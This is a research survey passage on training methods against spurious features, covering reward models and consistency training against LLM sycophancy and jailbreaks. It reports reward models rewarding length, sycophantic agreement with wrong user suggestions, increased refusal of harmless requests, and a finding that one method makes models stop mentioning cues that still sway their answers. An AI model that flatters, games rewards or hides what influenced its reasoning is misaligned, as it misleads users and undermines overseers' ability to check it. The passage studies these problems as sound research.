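Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, but it doesn't show the model the same example with a different spurious feature. Researchers have also tried adding a penalty to the loss when an irrelevant change affects a prediction.

### Two forms of objective

One form trains on the worst case. It uses the robust error that Khani and Liang define as part of the training loss:

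loss(y, M(x)) + α × max over x′ of loss(y, M(x′))

Here x′ ranges over the allowed altered versions of the input x, and α sets how much the worst of them counts. The other form penalizes the difference between two predictions:

loss(y, M(x)) + λ × distance(M(x), M(x′))

where x′ is one altered copy of x and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To use the worst-case loss, a developer must describe every allowed change, search for the most damaging one and know the correct answer. The difference penalty requires only pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction, so it also works on unlabelled examples. Consistency training for language models uses this kind of penalty. The penalties of Veitch and colleagues require only a record of the spurious feature, not altered copies of the inputs.

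In the blurred cow and camel photographs, a model that follows the background is wrong 5% of the time and one that follows the animal's shape is wrong 10% of the time. If the distance is 1 when the answer flips and 0 otherwise, the difference penalty raises the background model's total to 0.05 + λ and leaves the shape model's at 0.10, so training should favor the shape model once λ exceeds 0.05. With the worst-case loss, the totals are 0.05 + α and 0.10 + 0.10α, so the shape model has the lower total once α exceeds about 0.056.

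A model that always answers "cow" also escapes the difference penalty, but not the worst-case loss, which includes the correct label.

### Training on edited examples

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary loss and adds edited examples to the training data. In counterfactually augmented data, an editor makes a small change to an example so that its correct label changes. "A gripping film by a new director" might become "A tedious film by a new director", with the label changed from positive to negative. Both versions mention the new director, so only the adjective helps predict the label. The editor needs to know how to change the correct label but doesn't have to list any spurious features.

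*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) examines why this method had given mixed results on new kinds of data. Joshi and He found that the method can prevent a model from learning core features that the editors left unchanged. If editors change only the adjectives in a film review and leave "the plot makes sense" in both versions, the model will learn to treat a sensible plot as no more informative than the director's name. The edits can also strengthen existing spurious correlations, such as the one between negation and contradiction when editors create contradictions by adding "not".

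*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the method on sentence pairs like those in MNLI. Adding edited examples improved accuracy on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and it sometimes made models less robust to examples designed to challenge them. The paper still recommends edited examples for testing, but finds no obvious value in paying for them as training data if an edit takes as long to write as a new example.

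Later work tried to make the edits more varied. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieved relevant passages from a large text collection and had a language model use them in its edits. This improved accuracy on new kinds of data more than other ways of adding examples did, for both sentiment and sentence-pair tasks. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) also improved sentiment classification by allowing larger edits, though the edited texts still had to be fairly similar to the originals. *PairCFR* (2024) kept each original with its edited version and added a contrastive loss, which compares the model's internal representations of examples instead of treating each one separately.

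Varied edits therefore seem to help more than minimal ones. But these results mostly concern accuracy on other datasets, which can improve even if the flip rate doesn't fall.

### Marking the irrelevant region

A person can mark the pixels in a photograph that shouldn't matter. An earlier method, "right for the right reasons", penalizes the gradient of the model's output with respect to those pixels, which measures how quickly the output changes as they change. But a gradient describes only very small changes around one image, so a model's output can be flat at every training image and still change a great deal between them.

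Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, instead trained models to stay correct when the marked pixels change. Their objective is

loss(y, f(x)) + α × max over ‖ε‖∞ ≤ κ of loss(y, f(x + ε ⊙ m))

The mask m is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying the perturbation ε by m confines it to the irrelevant pixels. No pixel may change by more than κ.

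Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. One averages the loss over random noise. Another uses gradients to search for a damaging perturbation. The third calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the loss by passing ranges of values through the network. For example, if a pixel can lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and its weight is −3, its contribution lies between −1.2 and −0.6. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so this approximation suits only small networks.

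They tested these methods on three tasks with known spurious features:

- Handwritten digits, where half of each training image was a colour that revealed the label. In the test images, the colour pointed to a wrong label.
- Healthy and diseased plant leaves, where the background was spurious. The test images had a uniform background.
- Skin lesions from a collection called ISIC, where about half the benign images contained a coloured patch and the cancer images did not.

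The table shows worst-group accuracy. For the digits and leaves, the groups are simply the classes.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for the worst perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

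Searching for the worst perturbation worked better than random noise on all three tasks. On the digits, it worked well only in combination with the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant pixels, and illustrate the problem with a linear model. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label, and one core feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant features gives the core feature a weight of

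K / (K + D)

If K is 10, this weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but 0.025 with 390. Independent noise averages out over many pixels, so the model can still predict the label from the region's overall colour. Replacing the whole region with another class's colour would be a more relevant perturbation.

### Keeping the gradient small across the region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combined the two ideas in one penalty, called R4:

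loss(y, f(x)) + λ × max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

R4 penalizes the largest gradient anywhere within a distance ε of the image when only the marked pixels vary. If that gradient never exceeds 0.01, moving a distance of 2 within the region can change the output by at most 0.02. One version estimates the maximum from random samples, another searches for it, and a certified version calculates an upper limit from ranges, as Heo and colleagues did.

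To compare the trained models' sensitivity, Ghitu and colleagues calculated guaranteed upper and lower limits on each gradient as the marked pixels varied, and averaged the gap between them. They did the same for the core pixels. The table gives the average gap for the marked pixels, then its ratio to the average gap for the core pixels. Lower is better for both.

| Data | ERM | Gradient penalty | Certified R4 |
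|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a patch in the corner | 500 (1.497) | 4.4 (0.565) | 0.93 (0.024) |
| Skin images with an added patch | 6,700 (0.851) | 5,800 (0.992) | 1.3 (0.003) |
| ISIC skin lesions | 0.42 (0.933) | 0.0017 (0.835) | 0.90 (0.842) |
| Plant leaves | 4,000 (0.909) | 4,500 (0.970) | 89 (0.914) |

Certified R4 greatly reduced sensitivity on the two datasets with artificial patches. On ISIC, it was more than twice as sensitive to the marked pixels as ERM, but its sensitivity to core pixels rose even more, so the ratio of marked to core sensitivity improved from 0.933 to 0.842. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 71.5%, though results varied widely between runs. On the leaf dataset, sensitivity to the background fell by a factor of about 45, but the ratio hardly changed.

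The absolute figures are hard to compare between models, because multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten would multiply its gradients by ten without changing any of its answers. A low figure can also mean that the model responds to very little. On ISIC, the gradient penalty gave by far the lowest sensitivity to the marked pixels, but it made the model almost as insensitive to the core ones. Average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 82.0% for ERM.

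Ghitu and colleagues also tested deliberately flawed masks. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because the penalty then also suppressed core features. Masks that were too small had little effect. On digits with a patch, certified R4 worked about as well when most of the masks were missing. These results suggest that a few accurate masks are more useful than many carelessly drawn ones.

Another test varied the share of images with masks but left the ordinary penalty on large weights unchanged. Worst-group accuracy barely changed for any method that used such a penalty. Some of the robustness in earlier work may therefore have come from that penalty rather than from the human marking.

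### Invariance pair guidance

Masks work only if the irrelevant feature occupies a separate part of the image. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) instead uses pairs of images, such as the same bird on land and on water. The method penalizes the model when an internal feature contributes differently to a class score across the two images. A second term keeps images of different classes at least a fixed distance apart, so that the model can't satisfy the penalty by treating every image alike.

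At each training step, the method first updates the model to reduce the difference within pairs, then updates it to classify ordinary examples. It also measures the flip rate on the current batch of pairs. If the rate reaches a threshold, such as 10%, the method shrinks the gradient for the ordinary update to a fixed fraction of the gradient for the pairs. Below the threshold, it restores more of the ordinary gradient.

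One test of the method used a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph has the matching background. Reweighting can't help because the training data contain no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 37.9% with ERM, 83.9% with the method and 40 pairs, and 86.3% with 124 pairs. When the task was to name the background and ignore the bird, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 86.7%.

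These comparisons give the new method an advantage, because its training pairs show birds on backgrounds that the other models never saw. Training ERM on the same edited photographs would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty and how much from the extra images.

The method was less successful at classifying hair colour in the CelebA photographs, where the researchers used an image generator to change each person's apparent gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, well below the 88.9% they list for group DRO. Realistically changing a person's apparent gender often changes the hairstyle too, and generated images differ from real photographs in other ways. Each pair contained one real and one generated image, so the penalty also discouraged sensitivity to those differences.

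### When the perturbations are the wrong ones

Adversarial training, which uses a worst-case loss over small changes to the whole input, can make image classifiers rely more on backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues found. Their mathematics shows why the type of limit on the changes matters. For a linear model with weights θ, the worst perturbation of size ε turns the squared error into

(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)²

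An attack therefore does more damage when the weights are larger, but how their size ‖θ‖ is measured depends on the limit on the perturbation. If the limit applies to the square root of the perturbation's summed squares, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the summed squared weights. If it applies to each feature separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature carry almost the same signal on the same scale. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each. When the limit applies to the total perturbation, splitting the weight reduces the size of the weight vector from 1 to about 0.71, so adversarial training favors using both features. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the relevant size is the sum of the weights, which is 1 either way. But if the spurious feature has three times the scale, a weight of ⅓ on it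 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature, so adversarial training favors relying on it under the separate limit too.

The experiments were consistent with this. Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on objects shown against backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects shown against backgrounds from random classes. Nine of ten networks trained with the total limit lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than normally trained networks did, as did five of ten trained with the separate limit. For one type of network, the largest relative loss was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after normal training.

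Using a spurious feature can help a network resist attacks. In one experiment, adding a slight colour tint that correlated with the class made networks more accurate on attacked images that still had the tint. These networks would therefore have scored higher on a test of adversarial robustness because they relied on colour.

Adversarial training doesn't always have this effect. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature, trained on data in which the two were correlated and tested on data in which they weren't. Perturbations with a separate limit on each feature could improve test accuracy if the correlation was moderate, or if it was very strong and the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. If the correlation was strong and the spurious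 feature separated the classes more clearly, both kinds of perturbation could reduce test accuracy.

The experiments used only synthetic data because it is hard to measure how clearly a feature separates the classes in real images. They don't overturn the results on backgrounds, but they show that predicting whether adversarial training will help or harm requires knowing something about the features.

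### Reward models: Crome

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use these scores to train the language model. The reward model usually learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If r₁ and r₂ are its scores for two responses, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ converts any number into a probability. If people often preferred longer responses in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model may then learn to write longer responses that are no more helpful.

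*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds two kinds of synthetic pairs to the training data. For a causal pair, a language model improves or worsens one quality of a response, such as its accuracy, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. For a neutral pair, Crome attaches two responses to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, two explanations of photosynthesis are equally useless to someone who asked how to change a tyre.

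Causal pairs train the reward model with the usual preference loss. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on a neutral pair is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. The neutral pairs thus penalize score differences due to length or style, while the causal pairs encourage the model to respond to real differences in quality. The developer needs a language model that can identify the core features, but not a list of the spurious ones.

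On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the better response, Crome raised the accuracy of a model based on Gemma-2-9B from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method called RRM, which also trains on responses to other questions, reached 82.5%. Crome's largest advantage over RRM was 12.4 points, on safety questions, but some versions of Crome scored up to 3.3 points below RRM on difficult chat questions.

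Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters the same kinds of questions and responses without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The following results come from a version in which a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the synthetic pairs:

| Training | Original test | Altered test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
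| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome was 3.2 points more accurate than RRM on the altered test, but it already led by 2.6 points on the original test. The main version of Crome lost 19.8% of its original accuracy on the altered test, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM therefore comes from higher overall accuracy rather than greater stability. Crome clearly improved both compared with standard training.

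The neutral pairs contributed to robustness, since every version that included them did better on both tests than one trained with causal pairs alone. Neutral pairs with unrelated questions gave the best result on the original test. Another kind gave the best result on the altered test. In these pairs, a language model rewrote the worse response to match the content of the better one but kept its original style. Choosing between the two versions by accuracy on the original test would therefore have selected the less robust one.

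### Reward models: CausalRM

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve robustness without using altered responses. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second predictor uses the other part to predict which response people preferred, and training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. A further term ensures that the two parts together retain the original information, and another limits how much information each part can hold.

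The design doesn't guarantee that length or style will end up in the part not used to compute the reward. If length predicts people's preferences in the training data, keeping it in the part that determines the reward lowers the preference loss. The penalty on the amount of information discourages this, but it also applies to core features. So only tests can show whether the method works.

Yang and colleagues grouped preferred answers to maths problems by length and compared the average reward in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other models' rewards varied much more and tended to fall as answers got longer. Some of the variation in the other models could reflect quality, because the groups contained different answers rather than the same answers at different lengths.

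The second test planted a spurious feature. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. Among pairs where only one response had the phrase, people had preferred that response about 94% of the time. In the test data, 30% of both preferred and rejected responses had it, so it gave no information. The table compares accuracy with that of the same kind of model trained and tested without the added phrase:

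| Reward model | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | 11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | 8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | 1.7 |

GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also change the internal representation. The standard model's score is about what it would be if the model always chose the response with the phrase when only one response had it. Such a model would be right on half of those pairs, which make up 42% of the test, and would score about 62% overall.

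Across four other datasets, CausalRM's average drop was also smaller, at 1.1 points compared with 5.8 for the standard model. Yang and colleagues call the phrase sycophantic, but it doesn't express agreement with a user's opinion. The test shows that CausalRM can resist a stock opening, which is easier to separate from the content than flattery or deference.

The gains carried over to language models trained with these rewards. On two maths benchmarks, models trained with CausalRM averaged 74.0% correct final answers, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard reward model. On MATH, the harder of the two, accuracy was 53.3% before this training. It fell to 50.1% with the standard reward model and rose to 56.1% with CausalRM.

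### When robustness costs accuracy

Many of the gains in average accuracy in these trials come from test data that differ from the training data. The digits had misleading colours, the leaves had new backgrounds, and the Waterbirds test included combinations missing from training. To find out what robustness costs on i.i.d. data, the test has to keep the original correlations. Four comparisons come close to this:

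| Method and task | Accuracy before and after | Robustness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance pairs, hair colour | 94.9% → 90.8% | Worst-group accuracy: 47.8% → 74.7% |
| Search plus gradient penalty, six ImageNet classes | 96.4% → 94.6% | Relative core sensitivity: 47.9 → 65.0 |
| R4 with a search, six ImageNet classes | 99.1% → 99.1% | Relative core sensitivity: 48.5 → 68.5 |
| CausalRM, dialogue | 70.6% → 72.3% | Drop from the planted phrase: 11.4 → 1.7 points |

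Relative core sensitivity is higher when noise in the core region reduces accuracy more than noise in the irrelevant region does. The ImageNet result for R4 is encouraging but imprecise. The accuracies Ghitu and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of only 112 photographs, in which each photograph accounts for 0.9 percentage points of accuracy.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, adding a robustness term can't improve accuracy on i.i.d. data, because a model trained without the term could learn the same rule if that rule were the most accurate. The term lowers accuracy if the spurious feature adds information, as in the blurred photographs. With limited data, the term can improve accuracy, since a model that relies less on a spurious feature may learn the core features better. Robust self-training uses unlabelled data to recover accuracy for a similar reason.

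The reward models' results fit this account, but they have different causes. Crome adds information, because the language model that writes its pairs has already learned much about what makes a response accurate or safe. CausalRM uses the same preference data as the standard model, so its gain is better evidence that the objective itself can improve accuracy. But CausalRM's accuracy at choosing between solutions fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH problems and rose from 75.5% to 81.7% on easier ones.

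Average accuracy can also rise while performance on one group gets worse. In the ISIC experiment by Heo and colleagues, combining search with a gradient penalty raised average accuracy over the three groups from 77.3% to 79.6%. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 69.6%, but the share of cancers detected fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. In this dataset a missing patch is evidence of cancer, since only benign images have patches, and a model that ignores patches loses that evidence. A clinic could compensate by lowering the score at which the model reports cancer, but this would cause more false alarms. Comparing the two models at the same detection rate would show whether the robust one still makes fewer mistakes on benign lesions.

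## Trials of consistency training in language models

Consistency training applies the difference penalty to language models. It uses the model's own answer to an unaltered prompt as the target for its answer to the same prompt with an irrelevant cue added. Because the method uses no answer key, the training signal contains no information about whether the cue was right. The main objection to the method concerns what a model learns as a result.

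### The procedure

The simplest version is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe these steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Record the model's answer to it before any training.
3. Add a cue to the prompt, which makes the wrapped prompt.
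4. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped prompt.

In one of their examples, the question asks for 2 + 2 and offers 5 as answer A and 4 as answer B. The wrapped prompt adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Suppose the model chooses B with probability 0.98 on the clean prompt and 0.60 on the wrapped one. BCT's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. If q is the probability of B on the wrapped prompt, the average loss over many recordings is

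−[0.98 × log q + 0.02 × log(1 − q)]

The loss is 0.52 when q is 0.60 and reaches its minimum of 0.10 when q is 0.98, where the cue makes no difference. For longer answers, BCT sums the loss over all tokens.

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Its loss is

average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped, t, l) − h₀(clean, t, l)‖²

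Here h is the list of numbers that layer l passes on at token t, and h₀ is the same list before training. ACT uses no answers. It compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on all positions proved unstable. In the example, the cue comes first, so these tokens cover the whole question.

To check that matching activations would help, the researchers first copied the clean activations into the model while it processed the wrapped prompt. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. It gets 39% of the clean questions wrong, so if its errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, it would avoid the suggested one about 87% of the time even if it ignored the cue. Copying the activations therefore removed nearly all of the cue's effect.

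### Results on Gemma and Gemini models

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on questions from other benchmarks and tested them on MMLU. In the table, the first number is how often the model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested, and the second is its accuracy on the unaltered questions. The column for older answers gives results for ordinary fine-tuning on responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for Chua and colleagues.

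| Model | Before training | Older answers | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.8% / 52.8% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 70.3% / 77.3% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 64.0% / 65.3% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 81.4% / 66.4% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

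BCT raised the rate at which the Gemma models avoided the suggested answer by 10 to 13 points and slightly raised their MMLU accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran without its reasoning mode, was already much more resistant to the suggestions. BCT raised its avoidance rate by 3.2 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, while ACT raised the rate by 0.7 points and lowered accuracy by 2.5.

Training on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reduced Gemini's accuracy by 23.9 points and made it more sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the older model's answers. Consistency training avoids this problem by using new responses from the model itself as targets. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an extreme choice, and answers from a more recent predecessor might do less damage. The researchers' other experiments gave mixed evidence on this.

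Irpan and colleagues argue that developers should treat some alignment problems as failures of consistency. A model that answers correctly until a user states an opinion already has the ability it needs, so nobody has to write an ideal response for it to copy. If the developer later changes the rules for the model's behavior, newly recorded answers from the model will follow the new rules automatically. This argument depends on the model giving a good answer when the user hasn't stated an opinion. The researchers acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe or teach it to ignore too much. Consistency training also makes it harder to trick models into answering harmful requests (jailbreaking), but it can make them refuse more harmless ones.

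### On-policy, rate-matching and attention-based variants

BCT's recorded answers stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model answer the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores that answer as if it had followed the clean prompt. For each token yₜ, the difference is

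log P(yₜ | wrapped prompt) − log P₀(yₜ | clean prompt)

where P is the current model's probability, P₀ is the frozen copy's, and both also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training reduces the average difference, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two models have the same probabilities.

Across three models that reason before answering, the final answer matched a user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and 8.1% after on-policy training. Some of these matches are mistakes the models would have made without the suggestion. After on-policy training, adding the suggestion raised the match rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points. BCT also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original scores. The test questions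 were new but had the same format as the training data, and every suggestion was wrong.

Another problem with copying whole answers is that a clean answer never mentions the cue, so BCT trains a model not to mention it, even if the cue still affects the answer. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that BCT made Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b much less likely to mention a cue on questions where it still switched their answer. Someone reading the model's reasoning would then be less likely to notice the cue's influence.

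Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), samples many answers to both prompts and compares only how often the model chooses the cued option. If p is that rate on the wrapped prompt and p₀ is the rate on the clean one, each wrapped answer earns a reward of

−(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40% and 5%, following the cue earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14. RMCT reduced cue following on new types of cue in both models, whereas BCT did so only in Llama. It mostly preserved mentions of the cue, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the type of cue used in training less often. It also needs far more computation per question, with 128 sampled answers to each version.

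Attention consistency training (AttCT), from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, matches where the model looks. In a language model, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each. AttCT's loss is

average over layers, heads and tokens of JSD(clean weights, wrapped weights)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. After AttCT, the cue had 1.9% of its original effect on new questions, averaged over five models. But Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tried worked on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic.

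### Correct and wrong cues

None of these evaluations tested what happens when the user is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this for BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with each method on the same 1,213 questions, and wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Fourteen of the 27 predictions they scored were correct.

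Every method made the models less likely to follow a suggested answer, the type of cue used in training. Before training, a wrong suggestion overturned 55.5% of Llama's correct answers. This fell to 35.0% with BCT, 27.4% with AttCT, 23.6% with ACT and 4.2% with RMCT. The methods protected less well against five other types of cue, such as misleading worked examples, and BCT gave Llama no protection against these on average.

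AttCT's almost perfect earlier result seems to depend on familiar wording. The test used new questions, but its cue wordings came from the training data. Before any training, a suggestion raised Llama's rate of choosing the suggested answer on this test by 18.3 points. After training on the original data, the increase was only 0.5 points, but it was 6.2 points when Gupta and colleagues used training data without those exact wordings.

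To test selectivity, they took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one, placing the cue before the answer options. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training:

| Method | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
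|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct and wrong suggestions lost about the same amount of influence. This is a demanding test, because a model that doesn't know an answer may be unable to tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one.

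A model could do well by trusting itself when it is confident and the user when it is not, so a second comparison measures wrong cues on questions the model could answer unaided and correct cues on questions it couldn't. Gupta and colleagues called a method selective if it cut the rate at which models followed wrong cues by at least 5 points and the rate for correct cues by no more than half as much. No method came close to meeting this standard. The reduction for correct cues was 1.10 to 1.36 times the reduction for wrong ones, except with BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because wrong cues lost so little influence. These ratios somewhat overstate the imbalance because the models had followed correct cues more often to begin with. As proportions of the original rates, the two reductions were about equal for the other methods.

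The objectives explain much of this. If the model ignores the cue completely, BCT's predicted answers, ACT's activations and AttCT's attention weights all match the clean ones, and RMCT's rates are equal. Each objective is then at its best possible value, even if the model's answers are wrong, because no objective includes the correct answer.

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time on its own and 70% of the time when a user suggests the right answer. BCT trains the model to return to 30%, just as it would train away the effect of a wrong suggestion. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, 239 cues named the correct answer, but Gemma's recorded answer disagreed with the cue on 144 of those questions, and Llama's on 114. On those questions, BCT trained the models to reject correct suggestions.

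### Cues in a different position

Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. They then moved the cue and measured how much of the original following of wrong cues each method had removed:

| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0% | 79.1% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
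| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2% | 78.4% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4% | 91.8% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

A negative number means that cue following increased. Most of the reduction in cue following disappeared when the cue came after the answer options, even among cues that had been about equally influential before training. RMCT on Llama was the main exception. The results for RMCT on Gemma are inflated because the trained model had developed a preference for answering D. A stricter count that allows for this preference gives a reduction of 18% when the cue came after the options and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt.

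This weakness depends partly on the training data. Chua and colleagues' original recipe varied the position of the cue. When Gupta and colleagues also varied it, BCT removed 93.2% of wrong-cue following on Gemma and 55.4% on Llama for cues at the end of the prompt. On Llama, though, protection against cues before the question fell from 72.0% to 38.3%. Correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones on both models.

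### What remains inside the model

The same researchers had earlier identified a circuit, a small group of attention heads through which a cue influences the answer. To test whether consistency training removed it, they took questions on which a cue still misled the trained models and replaced the circuit's activations with those from the clean prompt. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The circuit therefore still works after training. However, most of the errors came from types of cue that the models had not been trained to resist, so the result is weaker evidence about the cue they had been trained to resist.

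In a further experiment, researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original model, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49–73% of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to weaken the signal before it reaches the circuit.

Later training might restore that signal. When Gupta and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions, all of them followed the trained cue more often. The rate rose from 11.6% to 18.5% in Gemma trained with BCT, but it also rose from 49.0% to 58.9% in the original model, so there was no clear sign that consistency training was especially easy to undo.

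### Training on whether the cue is right

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways to make BCT selective. One, Bayes-BCT, treats the user as a source who is right with probability r. With K options, it multiplies the model's original probability for the suggested option by r and its probability for every other option by (1 − r)/(K − 1), rescales the results to add up to 1, and samples the target answer from them. For example, with four options and an r of 0.8, an original probability of 30% for the suggested option becomes 84%.

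The other version, gold-gated BCT, uses an answer key. It keeps the model's recorded answer if that answer is correct, and replaces a wrong answer with the correct one if the cue names it. It discards the remaining examples, so every target is correct.

The following results for Gemma are averages over all four cue positions:

| Training | Reduction in following correct cues (points) | Reduction in following wrong cues (points) |
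|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| Same targets as BCT, no cue in the prompt | 16.9 | 16.2 |

Bayes-BCT and gold-gated BCT both preserved more of the influence of correct cues, but they also protected less against wrong ones. This is unsurprising for Bayes-BCT, whose targets move towards wrong suggestions as well as right ones. Gold-gated BCT is a fairer test of whether better targets can teach selectivity. It came closer to treating the two kinds of cue equally, but it did not favour correct ones. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong cues.

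The last row is a control that trained the models on their own answers, without any cues. It produced about half of BCT's effect on Gemma, so much of the change there came from fine-tuning itself. On Llama, the control increased cue following.

### Models that are already sycophantic

A model's clean answers are useful targets only if they don't contain the fault that training is meant to remove. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on models they had trained to misbehave. They made some models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on conversations in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. These models then tended to confirm incorrect answers too.

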